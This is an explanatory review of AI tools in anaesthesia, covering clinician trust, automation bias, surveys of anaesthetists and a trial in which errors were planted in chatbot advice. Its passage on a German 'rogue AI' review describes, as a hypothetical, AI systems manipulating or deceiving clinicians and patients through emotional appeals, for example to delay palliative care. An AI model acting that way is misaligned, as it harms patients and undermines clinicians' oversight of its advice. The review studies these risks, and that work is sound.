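# How anaesthetists and patients respond to AI: trust, automation bias and failed communication

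## AI in anaesthesia and what a disrupted interaction means

Anaesthesia is the medical care that keeps a patient free of pain, and often unconscious, during an operation. It starts before surgery, when an anaesthetist judges how well the patient will tolerate the procedure, and ends when the patient has recovered from the drugs. Only doctors do this work in some countries, while nurse anaesthetists share it in others. American authors often use "anesthesia provider" to cover both.

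In anaesthesia, artificial intelligence (AI) mostly means software that has learned patterns from earlier patients' records and applies them to a new patient. Some programs return a number, such as the probability of a complication. Others label an image, adjust a machine or write text. Dost, Turan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology* and found such software at nearly every stage of care, although much of their evidence comes from tests of the programs rather than daily practice.

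### One patient, from clinic to recovery

The example in this section is an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman who needs a shoulder operation. She encounters more AI than most real patients do, because the tools described here come from different hospitals and some exist mainly in studies.

Her first contact with AI may come at home, when she asks a chatbot how long she must fast or whether she could wake up during surgery. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text. Werry, Barry and colleagues (2026) write in *Anesthesiologists' Assessment of the Correctness, Completeness, and Coherence of ChatGPT Answers* that patients increasingly turn to these models for answers, and that the models are untested for that purpose.

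At the preoperative clinic, a program may calculate a patient's surgical risk. Singapore General Hospital introduced one such tool, CARES-ML, in 2023. Ang reports in *Singapore General Hospital assesses patients' surgery risk using predictive AI* that it uses the patient's medical history, test results and physical status class (a standard grade of general health that an anaesthetist assigns) to produce a risk report and a score. According to the hospital's announcement, *SGH deploys prediction-based AI tool to better assess patient's surgery risk* (2023), the score may inform decisions about what level of care the patient needs and whether postponing surgery would be safer. Ang also reports an accuracy above 90% in testing at the hospital. It is hard to judge the tool from that figure alone, because serious complications are uncommon and a program that predicted none for anybody would also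 be right most of the time.

The same clinic has an LLM adviser called PEACH (Perioperative AI Chatbot), which draws on more than 400 pages of the hospital's own guidelines for care around an operation. The doctor enters details from the patient's record, and the chatbot suggests a risk profile and an anaesthetic plan and cites the protocols behind them. It can also draft referral letters and patient instructions (SingHealth, *SGH-grown PEACH keeps patients safe*, 2025). The Straits Times (2025), in *AI chatbot to help SGH save money, time with pre-surgery assessments*, reported about 98% accuracy across 240 interactions. In a randomised crossover trial, Ke, Yang Ong and colleagues (2025) found no significant overall reduction in documentation time, but a saving of 5.77 minutes for patients of moderate complexity. The Straits Times article overstated this result by reporting a saving of nearly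 six minutes per patient.

General-purpose chatbots have had mixed results at similar tasks. Dost and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT-4 assigned physical status classes to 2,851 patients. Its agreement with anaesthetists had a kappa of 0.858 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Anaesthetists often disagree with one another about these classes, so matching them is less impressive than it looks. In another study they cite, ChatGPT's care plans for ten hypothetical patients fell short of minimum clinical standards.

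On the day of surgery the anaesthetist may numb the woman's shoulder with a nerve block, an injection of local anaesthetic beside a nerve. Ultrasound shows the tissue in shades of grey, and beginners find the nerve hard to pick out. *Artificial intelligence in anesthesiology education* (2026) describes ScanNav, a commercial device that uses a neural network to recognise anatomical structures and colour them on the ultrasound image as the probe moves. The anaesthetist still chooses where the needle goes. *Artificial intelligence revolutionizing anesthesia management* reports that ScanNav identified structures correctly 93.5% of the time in 720 clinical videos covering nine block regions.

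A patient's blood pressure may fall under anaesthesia. Harm to the heart, kidneys and brain becomes more likely when mean arterial pressure drops below 65 mmHg, especially if it stays there. The Hypotension Prediction Index is a program that analyses 23 features of the arterial pressure wave and estimates the chance of such a drop several minutes ahead. *Advancing a Hybrid Decision-Making Model in Anesthesiology* describes a trial in which an alert sounded when the predicted risk passed 85%, and clinicians then followed a set procedure to find and treat the cause.

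Unlike a system that only gives warnings, a closed-loop system adjusts a drug dose by itself. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, software uses the recording to estimate how deeply the patient is anaesthetised, and an infusion pump gives more or less drug to keep that depth at its target. The cycle then repeats. Dost and colleagues cite models that sort patients into four states, from awake to deep anaesthesia, with about 89% accuracy. The anaesthetist supervises the system instead of choosing each dose.

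At the end of the operation the anaesthetist must decide when to remove the breathing tube and where the patient should recover. Researchers have tested AI on both decisions. One team searched the records of 89,279 patients who had head, neck or jaw surgery and found 77 in whom removal of the tube failed. Their best model scored 0.74 for distinguishing these patients from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate study, ChatGPT correctly predicted whether patients would need intensive care in 65.5% of 406 cases. Neither result would justify leaving the decision to the software.

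### What is in routine use in 2026

| Tool | Who receives the output | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preoperative risk score | Anaesthetist | Routine at some hospitals |
| LLM adviser | Anaesthetist | In regular use at one Singapore clinic; general chatbots remain experimental as clinical advisers |
| Ultrasound highlighting | Anaesthetist | On the market in several jurisdictions, mainly a training aid |
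| Hypotension warning | Anaesthetist | On the market and in some operating theatres; benefit disputed |
| Closed-loop drug delivery | Infusion pump, with an anaesthetist supervising | Best regarded as experimental |
| Patient chatbot | Patient | In public use, outside the hospital's control |

There are few firm figures on how widely AI is used in anaesthesia. Warner, Stucky and colleagues (2026) write in *The Cognitive Transaction* that risk scores, blood-pressure prediction and decision support are in use in operating rooms at major health systems, but they give no counts. Theilen, Kramer and colleagues (2026) do give figures in *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, but their survey of clinicians is old, having run from January to July 2023. Of 510 respondents, 36.8% regularly encountered AI at work. The most common kind was closed-loop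 ventilation, which 68.2% had encountered at least once. In closed-loop ventilation a machine adjusts the patient's breathing support, which is different from automated drug delivery. Only two respondents mentioned generative AI such as ChatGPT. The invitation went to almost 39,000 people, so those who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

The survey closed more than a year before PEACH started, so it does not measure how many anaesthetists consult an LLM now. General practice gives some idea of the pace of adoption. In *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, 25% of 1,005 UK family doctors reported using generative AI in clinical work in January 2025.

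Authorisation to sell a device is also a poor guide to its use. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 AI authorisations by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to June 2026. The anaesthesiology panel reviewed only 30 of them, against 1,230 for radiology. At least half of the recent anaesthesiology authorisations were for home sleep apnoea tests. Anaesthetists may also use devices reviewed by other panels, so 30 is not a full count of their tools.

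The hypotension warning shows that a tool can have regulatory clearance without being accepted in practice. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (2026) treats its FDA clearance as a milestone, while *Artificial intelligence in anesthesiology education* (2026) describes the system as still in clinical exploration. These descriptions can both be true, because clearance lets a company sell the product but does not settle whether patients do better. Ultrasound highlighting is in a similar position. Dost and colleagues judge that it cannot yet replace expert judgement in difficult anatomy, and *Reshaping Anesthesia with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes its limited spread to barriers in policy, education and infrastructure. Dost and colleagues also list closed-loop drug delivery among the opportunities of AI, but give no figures for routine use.

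### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Every tool in the table, including the infusion pump, leaves a person with something to decide. *Trust* is that person's belief that a system will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is whether they follow, adapt or reject its output. The two can differ. An anaesthetist may say in a survey that she distrusts hypotension warnings and still act on every one, because treating the patient is easier than explaining afterwards why she did not.

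The aim is *calibrated reliance*, which means following a system's advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Warner and colleagues stress that this has to hold case by case. A clinician who follows 80% of the advice from a program that is right 80% of the time may still be accepting some wrong advice and rejecting some that is right. Outcomes are also an unreliable guide to when to trust the system, because a provider who defers to it and sees the patient do well may gradually start accepting whatever it recommends.

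*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. It produces two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, the clinician does something wrong because the system advised it. For example, someone lowers the operating table but leaves the pressure sensor above the level of the patient's heart. The monitor then shows a falsely low blood pressure and sounds a warning, and the anaesthetist gives a drug to raise a pressure that was normal. In an *omission error*, the clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when ultrasound software leaves a blood vessel uncoloured and the anaesthetist does not look for it.

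*Under-reliance* is the opposite failure, ignoring or rejecting output that would have improved the decision. It can be mistaken for good judgement, because an anaesthetist who overrides a risk score may be dismissing sound advice or may have noticed something about the patient that was not in the model's input. Warner and colleagues want researchers to separate these cases, but they blur the terms themselves when they name automation bias as a possible reason for diverging from an AI output, since automation bias leads people to agree with the output.

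### The disrupted interaction

The phrase "disrupted doctor-AI or patient-AI interaction" comes from *Rogue Artificial Intelligence in der Anästhesie* (Luckscheiter, Zink and colleagues, 2026), a German narrative review. The review is mainly about "rogue AI", meaning systems that behave unpredictably, maliciously or against their intended purpose. Its summary lists disrupted interaction as one of several problems that such systems could conceivably cause in anaesthesia.

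Luckscheiter and colleagues list two forms of disrupted interaction in their table of definitions. In the first, hallucinations (false statements that a model generates in convincing language), other false claims and misunderstandings affect a person's trust in the AI. In the second, people form social and sometimes emotional relationships with an AI, which leaves them open to manipulation, dependence or deception. The authors add that neither form is rogue AI in itself, but both can worsen a fault inside the program or weaken the outside check that should catch it.

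For the emotional form, they rely on a press report of a man who believed that a chatbot had consciousness and free will and who resisted changes to the program. They suggest that people attribute these qualities to software because it appears to have feelings and a personality, and seems to remember and plan. In a hypothetical hospital scenario, the worry is that a clinician or patient who is attached to a system might give in to an emotional appeal from it, for instance by putting off a change to palliative care.

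The review found no actual case in anaesthesia. Luckscheiter and colleagues suggest this is because AI in patient care is still largely experimental, approval requirements are demanding, and a human must sign off on what the software proposes. They also acknowledge that cases may have gone unpublished. Their search could have missed others, because they looked for the term "rogue AI" and selected examples without a systematic count. A paper about an anaesthetist who ignored a correct warning would be unlikely to use that term. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that interactions in anaesthesia go well.

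A broader definition is more useful for clinical work. A *disrupted interaction* is an exchange between a person and an AI system in which misplaced trust, misunderstanding or manipulation leads to a worse decision. This can happen even when the software works correctly, such as when an anaesthetist silences a correct warning out of habit, as well as when she follows a false one.

### The cognitive transaction

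Warner and colleagues call the point at which such a disruption happens the *cognitive transaction*, the moment when a provider, in the middle of a case, must decide what to do with an AI output. They argue that researchers have studied how well the models predict and how organisations adopt them, but have largely overlooked this moment. The transaction is a single event that an observer could in principle record and measure, unlike trust, which is a disposition that builds up over time, or situation awareness, which is the continuing process of keeping track of the patient and the equipment.

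AI gives anaesthetists a new kind of number, one they cannot check at the bedside as they can a monitor reading. If a pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger, shows an oxygen saturation of 88%, the anaesthetist knows that this is low and can look at the patient's colour, move the probe to another finger and inspect the breathing circuit. If an AI tool shows a risk of 0.73 and the model is well calibrated, about 73 of every 100 similar patients will have the complication, but she cannot tell at the bedside whether this patient is one of them. The number depends on earlier patients whom she did not choose and on features that she may be unable to inspect, and the display rarely includes a margin of error.

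Waiting does not fully settle the question either, because if she treats and no complication follows, the treatment may have worked or the patient may have been among the other 27. The contrast is strongest for a risk score calculated before surgery. With a hypotension warning, she can at least watch the blood pressure over the next few minutes, if she delays treatment long enough.

Much of the research on how clinicians use AI comes from radiology and other fields, and Warner and colleagues give three reasons why it may not apply to anaesthesia. First, a doctor who receives a sepsis alert on a ward can usually reflect and consult a colleague, but a sudden fall in blood pressure during surgery leaves almost no time for either. Second, the anaesthetist is already managing a ventilator, infusion pumps and monitors, often while tired or interrupted, and an alert is one more demand on their attention.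 Third, radiologists have worked with image-reading software for years, whereas anaesthetists have no comparable professional norms for questioning or overriding a probability.

These reasons for doubt are plausible, but *The Cognitive Transaction* is a research agenda supported by argument, with no participants or measured decisions. Time pressure might make anaesthetists more likely to accept advice or more likely to ignore it. Finding out which requires studies that give them realistic cases, some with errors planted in the advice. Warner and colleagues also developed their argument mainly for risk scores and predictive alerts, and they leave open whether it applies to systems that write free text. A doctor consulting PEACH in a clinic has minutes to read the answer and look up the protocol it cites, so findings from radiology may apply more readily there than in the operating theatre.

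## How anaesthetists decide whether to trust AI advice

Anaesthetists can rarely retrace how an AI program reached a warning, so they have to decide how far to trust it. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on many kinds of automated system and concluded that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand fully. Their theory comes from engineering psychology and was not developed specifically for the operating theatre.

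### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trusting a system: performance, process and purpose. Performance is the system's record, such as how often blood pressure fell after a hypotension warning. Process is how the system works. An anaesthetist who knows that the program reads the shape of the arterial pressure wave will be wary of it when a kink in the line flattens the wave. Purpose is what the designers built the system to do. If they built a risk score to help allocate intensive care beds, an anaesthetist may reasonably trust it less when deciding whether to postpone an operation.

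An AI system with a good record may not perform as well in a new hospital or with a different kind of patient, and knowing how it works helps a clinician predict when it will fail. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), writing about automation outside medicine, describe definitions of trust in which the operator first forms an accurate mental model of the system and then considers how well it does its job. Anaesthetists often start instead with the AI's outputs, which they see every day, and may never learn how it produces them.

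Trust also depends on the person and the situation. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) uses a model by Hoff and Bashir that separates a person's general tendency to trust machines from the effects of the situation and what she has learned by using the system. Self-confidence also affects trust, because clinicians compare the tool with themselves. A consultant who has done thousands of nerve blocks has less reason than a trainee to consult a coloured ultrasound image.

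Workload can increase or decrease reliance on AI advice, because both checking the advice and reading it take effort. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) list trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on whether people use automation. They add that these influences interact, and that large differences between individuals make use difficult to predict.

### Why one case can shift trust too far

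Suppose an anaesthetist has seen 20 warnings from a tool and 16 of them (80%) were true. The next warning will bring that figure down to 76% if it is false or up to 81% if it is true, so neither result should change her opinion much. But if she responds to a false warning with a drug that sends the patient's blood pressure dangerously high, she will probably remember that case better than the 16 uneventful ones.

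An exaggerated reaction is also hard to correct. An anaesthetist who stops looking at the tool after a bad failure will not see its later correct warnings, and one who stops checking it after a spectacular success will not notice its mistakes.

A single failure sometimes justifies a large loss of trust, because it exposes a fault that will recur. One anaesthetist in a German interview study pointed out that a doctor can decide on the spot to give fentanyl, a strong opioid, and that the AI has no record of it unless somebody enters the dose. A tool that gives bad advice for this reason will do so again whenever the entry is late. After a failure, the anaesthetist needs to find out whether it was an error to be expected from a tool that is right 80% of the time or a sign of a defect like this one.

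Distrust can also spread from one product to another. In the international survey by Theilen and colleagues, 77.3% of respondents were sceptical of AI because earlier digital tools had not met their expectations. A frustrating records system gives anaesthetists reason to doubt how their hospital introduces software, but it is little evidence of whether a hypotension model is accurate.

### Separating trust from reliance

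Research on automation has long recorded errors in both directions. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, note that operators often under-use automated aids and also rely on them too much. Lee and See call inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the rejection of a capable system "disuse". For a single piece of advice, there are four possible results:

| | Clinician follows it | Clinician does not follow it |
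|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Commission error | Appropriate rejection |

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians accept a system's advice, but this acceptance rate combines the two cells in the left-hand column. Imagine two anaesthetists who each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right:

| | Right, followed | Right, rejected | Wrong, followed | Wrong, rejected |
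|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetist A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Anaesthetist B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Anaesthetists A and B both accept 80% of the advice from a tool that is right 80% of the time. A accepts all the right advice and rejects all the wrong advice. B accepts 75% of the right advice and all the wrong advice, so B responds correctly in only 60 of 100 cases and would have done better by accepting everything. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to measure the share of right advice that each follows and, separately, the share of wrong advice that each rejects.

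Even these figures can mislead. An anaesthetist who already planned to give fluid has not relied on a recommendation to give it, even though she agrees with it, so researchers have to record her plan before she sees the advice. Lee and See also caution that reliance is often a matter of degree, as when a clinician gives half the suggested dose. Omission errors fit into the table only if the researcher counts the tool's silence as advice that nothing is wrong.

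### When a warning is worth acting on

Predictive warnings raise a further difficulty, because it can be sensible to act on a warning that will probably turn out to be false. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *B* the net benefit of treating a true case, and *C* the harm of treating a false one. On average, treatment then gains *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger than the cost, which gives the rule:

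treat if *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a mild treatment has a benefit of 4 and a harm of 1, in whatever units the clinician uses to compare them, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. If ten patients each have a warning with a 30% chance of being true, about three will benefit from treatment, for a total gain of 12, and seven will be treated unnecessarily, for a total harm of 7. Treating all ten is better than treating none, even though most of them did not need it.

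If the only suitable drug were riskier, with the same benefit of 4 but a harm of 6, the threshold would rise to 6/(4 + 6), or 60%. Treating the same ten patients would bring a gain of 12 and a harm of 42. An anaesthetist who withholds this drug after a 30% warning may still believe that estimate completely.

The rule also implies that distrust of the tool should change her decision only when it moves the probability across the threshold. If she thinks the tool exaggerates, she might read its 30% as 25%, which is still above the threshold for the mild treatment. If she reads it as 15%, she should hold back. What she sees in the patient can also move the probability across the threshold. For an average warning, *p* is the tool's positive predictive value, the share of its warnings that turn out to be true, but a damped arterial line makes a particular warning less believable than average, and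 sudden bleeding makes it more believable.

Nobody can measure *B* and *C* exactly, and both vary between patients. The rule also leaves out a third choice, which is to glance at the patient and the sensor first. This does almost no harm, so it is worthwhile at a much lower probability than an injection, provided the anaesthetist has time and the warnings do not come constantly.

Researchers should therefore not grade a decision only by its outcome. A clinician who gave the mild treatment to all ten patients treated seven unnecessarily but made no bad decisions. The two-by-two table works best for advice that is plainly right or wrong, such as a label on an ultrasound image. When the advice is a probability, it is fairer to judge whether the clinician acted sensibly on what she knew at the time.

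### What anaesthetists say about AI

Surveys of anaesthetists measure something much looser, usually whether they favour AI or would be willing to use it. Many of these surveys are now out of date. *Physician use of AI doubles as confidence grows, AMA survey finds* (Iversen, 2026) reports that 81% of physicians in an American Medical Association survey used AI in their work in 2026, compared with 38% in 2023. Those figures cover all specialties and any professional use, but they suggest that anaesthetists surveyed in 2021 had far less experience of AI than their colleagues have today.

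The largest of the early surveys took place in the United States in 2021. Estrada Alamo, Diatta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthetic Care*, found that 48% of the physician anesthesiologists who replied had a positive attitude to using AI in practice. Yet 83% expected AI to outperform them within a decade at predicting adverse events around surgery. Many evidently expected AI to perform well but were not enthusiastic about it, which fits Lee and See's view that performance is only one ground for trust. The barrier they named most often, at 60%, was that they could not see how the algorithms worked.

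European surveys gave higher figures. *Expectations of Anesthesiology and Intensive Care Professionals Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Kloka, 2023) found that almost all of 701 respondents in 2021 expected early warning systems to be beneficial, but 92% expected technical problems. In a 2022 survey reported in *Artificial intelligence and telemedicine in the field of anaesthesiology, intensive care* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2023), 87.3% of respondents said they would use AI-generated scores. Theilen and colleagues reported that 94.7% of respondents were willing to use AI decision support in 2023.

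The questions differed too much for the steady rise in these percentages to show that trust increased. The American survey counted neutral answers as not positive. Theilen and colleagues used a six-point scale without a neutral option and counted "somewhat agree" as agreement. If only "agree" and "strongly agree" count, their figure falls from 94.7% to about 74.5%.

The more recent surveys are also favourable. *The use of artificial intelligence in anesthesiology* (Erel and Kiliç, 2025) found positive attitudes in 69.6% of 293 Turkish anaesthetists, although 87.3% were concerned about unclear liability. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative and Pain Care* (Bhimbha, Motghare and colleagues, 2026) found that 84.4% of respondents in Gujarat, India, believed AI would make their work easier. Only 63.6% knew that it had a role in anaesthesia, and only 24.2% had read any articles about it. The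 survey also rated 21.3% as having "good" knowledge, but this means little because "good" covered only the top quarter of respondents' own scores.

Anaesthetists express more doubts in interviews than in questionnaires. For *Attitudes of Anesthesiologists toward Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* (2023), Henckert, Malorgio and colleagues interviewed 21 anaesthetists at two German university hospitals for about ten minutes each. The researchers divided the transcripts into statements and sorted them by theme. Of 105 statements about advantages and disadvantages, 59 were negative, and 38 of those concerned human-computer interaction, such as lost skills or what to do when the doctor and the AI disagree. The interviewees were more positive about prediction, with 32 favourable statements out of 67 and only six that were plainly negative. In another ten, they said that prediction was impossible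 or the technology too immature.

Henckert and colleagues then turned the most common themes into six statements and sent them to 70 anaesthetists at three hospitals, including the original interviewees. At least three-quarters of the 49 who answered agreed with each statement except the one about whether they currently used AI. The researchers acknowledge that the questionnaire may have been somewhat leading, and the respondents were young, with a median age of 34. Their agreement doesn't show that the doubts raised in the interviews were unusual.

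### Who is more trusting, and with which tasks

Respondents who had already used AI tended to be more positive about it in the surveys by Kloka, by Theilen and colleagues, and by Erel and Kiliç. In Kloka's survey the difference was small, with an average benefit rating of 3.22 among those with previous contact and 3.01 among the rest. Experience may build trust, or people who like AI may seek it out. A survey that questions each person once cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether the added trust is justified. Theilen and colleagues found that experienced users worried less about being misled by inaccurate results, which could mean that they had learned when to rely on the software or had become complacent.

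The evidence on seniority is contradictory. *Attitudes of Jordanian Anesthesiologists and Anesthesia Residents towards Artificial Intelligence* (Bsisu, Alqassieh and colleagues, 2024) compared 74 residents with 44 specialists. On a five-point scale, residents rated AI's role in predicting events under anaesthesia at 3.5 and specialists rated it at 2.9. But the study made ten such comparisons, which gives about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The paper reports that none of the differences remains significant after correction. It also concludes that hesitancy is decreasing with newer generations, which a single survey can't show.

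Older respondents were also less enthusiastic in Kloka's survey and in that of Theilen and colleagues, but in the American survey, anesthesiologists with more than 20 years of experience had 1.8 times the odds of a positive attitude. In a single analysis, Erel and Kiliç found that respondents aged 46 to 55 were more positive and those with over 15 years of experience were less so. Age and experience rise together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically, and neither estimate deserves much weight. A hospital could not safely assume from these results that its trainees will over-trust AI or that its consultants will resist it.

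The task seems to affect trust more consistently. The Jordanian doctors gave their highest rating, 3.8, to risk assessment before surgery, and rated decisions during complications at 3.1. Turkish anaesthetists accepted AI for preoperative assessment and education but were sceptical about invasive procedures. Outside anaesthesia, Darla and colleagues found a similar pattern in 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at one American health system. In hypothetical cases, 75% would trust AI for a stable patient and 44% for a critically ill one. Caution makes sense when a mistake could do more harm, but correct treatment may also help a very sick patient more. By the threshold rule, severe illness alone is therefore not enough reason to reject the advice.

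The samples behind the anaesthesia surveys vary greatly:

| Survey | Fieldwork or publication | Respondents | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estrada Alamo and colleagues | May–June 2021 | US physician anesthesiologists | 1,086 of 27,056 (4%) |
| Kloka | 2021 | European society members | 728 of 9,294 (8%), 701 analysed |
| Bignami and colleagues | June–October 2022 | European society members | 220 of 4,465 (5%) |
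| Henckert and colleagues | July–August 2022 | Three German and Swiss university hospitals | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| Theilen and colleagues | January–July 2023 | European society mailing list and public link | 510, against 38,965 emails delivered |
| Bsisu and colleagues | October–November 2023 | Jordanian public teaching hospitals | 118 of 273 (43%) |
| Erel and Kiliç | Published 2025 | Anaesthetists across Turkey | 293 valid replies |
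| Bhimbha and colleagues | Published July 2026 | Six cities in Gujarat | 385 of 800 (48%) |

The surveys with the most replies tend to have the lowest response rates, so self-selection is a particular concern for them. The Gujarat survey's response rate was higher, at 48%, but it is hard to interpret because the number of replies exactly matches the target the researchers calculated in advance. They may have stopped recruiting when they reached it.

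### Why attitudes do not predict behaviour in theatre

None of these surveys compared respondents' answers with what they later did in theatre. The two are likely to differ, because respondents think about AI in general, while an anaesthetist in theatre has perhaps a minute to respond to one warning about one patient. Her decision depends on the drugs available, her workload and the patient's condition as well as her opinion of the software.

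Fear of blame can widen the gap. An anaesthetist whom Henckert and colleagues interviewed called going against an AI recommendation a moral dilemma and asked, "What if the patient then dies?" A local protocol that requires a response to every alert would have a similar effect.

The same person can also hold attitudes that point to different behaviour. In the survey by Theilen and colleagues, 94.7% of respondents were willing to use AI decision support, and 81.4% feared that clinicians would come to accept its recommendations without reflection. At least 76% must therefore have held both views. Their answers do not show whether they would check the advice carefully or accept it without reflection themselves.

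Willingness to use a tool is not evidence of trust either. Bignami and colleagues cite a survey of intensive care staff in which 88 of 125 either did not trust AI decision support or were neutral about it. In their own survey, most respondents said they would use AI scores. The two surveys had different respondents, so the contrast is only suggestive. But a clinician could sensibly give both answers if she wants to see the score and decide each time whether to believe it.

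## Automation bias and the acceptance of wrong advice

Researchers test how doctors respond to bad advice from a program by inserting errors into the advice and checking whether those errors appear in the doctors' decisions. Only one experiment in this section, a study of junior doctors in Guangdong, China, took place in anaesthesia. The rest come from intensive care, radiology, pathology and general practice, where the tasks and the time available are different.

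### How wrong advice becomes a wrong action

A junior anaesthetist might be planning care for an 80-year-old man with a broken hip. His record mentions severe narrowing of the aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart. A chatbot recommends a spinal anaesthetic, an injection that numbs the lower body, and gives a suitable dose and several good reasons. The advice is plausible because it would suit many patients with a broken hip. But a spinal anaesthetic can lower blood pressure sharply, and this man's heart may be unable to compensate.

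Without the chatbot, she would probably have read the record to find out what could go wrong with each technique. Given a finished plan, she tends to check only what is in it. She confirms that the dose and the patient's clotting results are fine, but nothing on the screen prompts her to check the valve.

Anaesthetists often accept only part of the wrong advice. An anaesthetist may lower the dose because of the patient's age and feel that she has reviewed the advice critically, although she has kept its one dangerous part. Until she injects the drug, a colleague's question or a second look at the heart scan could still stop the error, but afterwards she can only treat the consequences.

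How much an anaesthetist checks an AI's advice depends partly on how much work checking takes, and thorough checking uses up the time that the tool was supposed to save. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that a radiologist can easily inspect a highlighted spot on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped doctors more with detecting abnormalities than with diagnosis. By the same reasoning, a single drug dose would be safer to delegate than a whole anaesthetic plan, because the anaesthetist can compare the dose with a reference in seconds.

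People may respond to advice in much the same way whoever gives it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. The junior might have accepted advice to give a spinal anaesthetic just as readily from a consultant, although a consultant would usually have asked about the man's heart.

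### The Guangdong study of junior anaesthetists

*Bridging the experience gap* (Yang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether an LLM could bring junior anaesthetists closer to the standard of experienced ones. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the study recruited 32 juniors with one to three years of training at Guangdong Provincial People's Hospital. It randomly assigned 16 to work alone and 16 to use DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese LLM that works through a problem in steps before answering. Another 16 anaesthetists, each with at least 15 years' experience, worked without AI as a non-randomised benchmark.

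All 48 participants answered the same 20 written cases, five each on the airway, blood pressure and circulation, drugs, and crises. The juniors with AI first wrote their own plan, then put the case to the chatbot and decided whether to adopt, adapt or reject its advice. Two experts who did not know which group had written an answer scored each final plan from 0 to 5 for accuracy, comprehensiveness and safety, for a maximum of 100 on each scale across the 20 cases.

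| | Juniors alone | Juniors with DeepSeek-R1 | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.67 | 86.00 | 91.67 |
| Comprehensiveness | 53.67 | 84.33 | 90.67 |
| Safety | 70.67 | 90.33 | 94.33 |
| Time taken (minutes) | 33.8 | 33.3 | 28.1 |

The chatbot raised accuracy by about 24 points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, was roughly 15 to 34. The chatbot closed 94% of the gap between juniors and seniors on drug questions and 92% on circulation, but only 48% on the airway. Yang and colleagues suggest that airway decisions depend on intuition from hands-on practice, which a text model cannot supply. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

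Five of the 20 cases contained a planted error. Two gave wrong doses, such as milligrams instead of micrograms, a thousandfold difference. Two left out a serious contraindication, such as a severely narrowed heart valve, and one misstated how quickly a muscle relaxant works and wears off. The researchers designed the errors so that a senior would spot them easily but a tired or over-reliant junior might miss them.

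| Planted error | Juniors with AI who detected it | Seniors who detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose (2 cases) | 11 of 32 (34%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| Missed contraindication (2 cases) | 9 of 32 (28%) | 29 of 32 (91%) |
| Drug timing (1 case) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
| All five cases | 22 of 80 (27.5%) | 73 of 80 (91%) |

The juniors missed 58 of 80 planted errors. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of those errors the juniors accepted into their final plans, which would measure commission errors. A junior could miss a wrong dose in the chatbot's answer and still write the correct one by keeping the dose from her first plan.

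The adoption rate does not fill this gap. Yang and colleagues report that the juniors adopted 65% of the chatbot's suggestions and modified the other 35%. These figures add up to 100%, so none of the suggestions were counted as rejected, even though the juniors were free to reject them. The figures also combine right and wrong advice, and three-quarters of the cases had no planted error.

The scores suggest that many of the overlooked errors either never reached the final plans or led to only small deductions. The 15 cases without a planted error could contribute at most 75 points to the accuracy score, so the juniors with AI, who averaged 86, must have earned at least 11 of the 25 points available in the other five. They averaged 91.52% on drug questions, where the paper appears to place both dosage errors. Even with perfect marks on the other three drug cases, they would have needed about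 79% on the two with wrong doses to reach that average.

The comparison with seniors is also hard to interpret. According to the study's methods, the seniors worked without the chatbot, so it is unclear how they could have detected errors in its advice. They may have reviewed the advice separately, or "detected" may mean that they did not make the same mistake in their own plans. The juniors who worked alone would have been a more useful comparison. If they also forgot about the heart valve, the problem was a lack of knowledge that the chatbot failed to correct, rather than automation bias.

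It is also unclear how the planted errors reached the juniors. The paper says that they typed each case into DeepSeek's public website, which would have written a new answer every time, but also that the researchers inserted errors by hand into "response templates". The juniors must have seen edited text in five cases, but Yang and colleagues do not explain how they substituted it or whether it looked different. The paper also gives two descriptions of the errors. One lists the wrong doses and missed contraindications above, and the other lists misidentified anatomy and a misdiagnosed cause of low blood pressure.

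If 33.3 minutes covers the whole test, as the abstract indicates, the juniors with AI spent an average of 100 seconds on each case. In that time they had to write a plan, consult the chatbot, read its answer and revise the plan, which would have left very little time for checking. Surprisingly, they finished as quickly as juniors who wrote only one plan.

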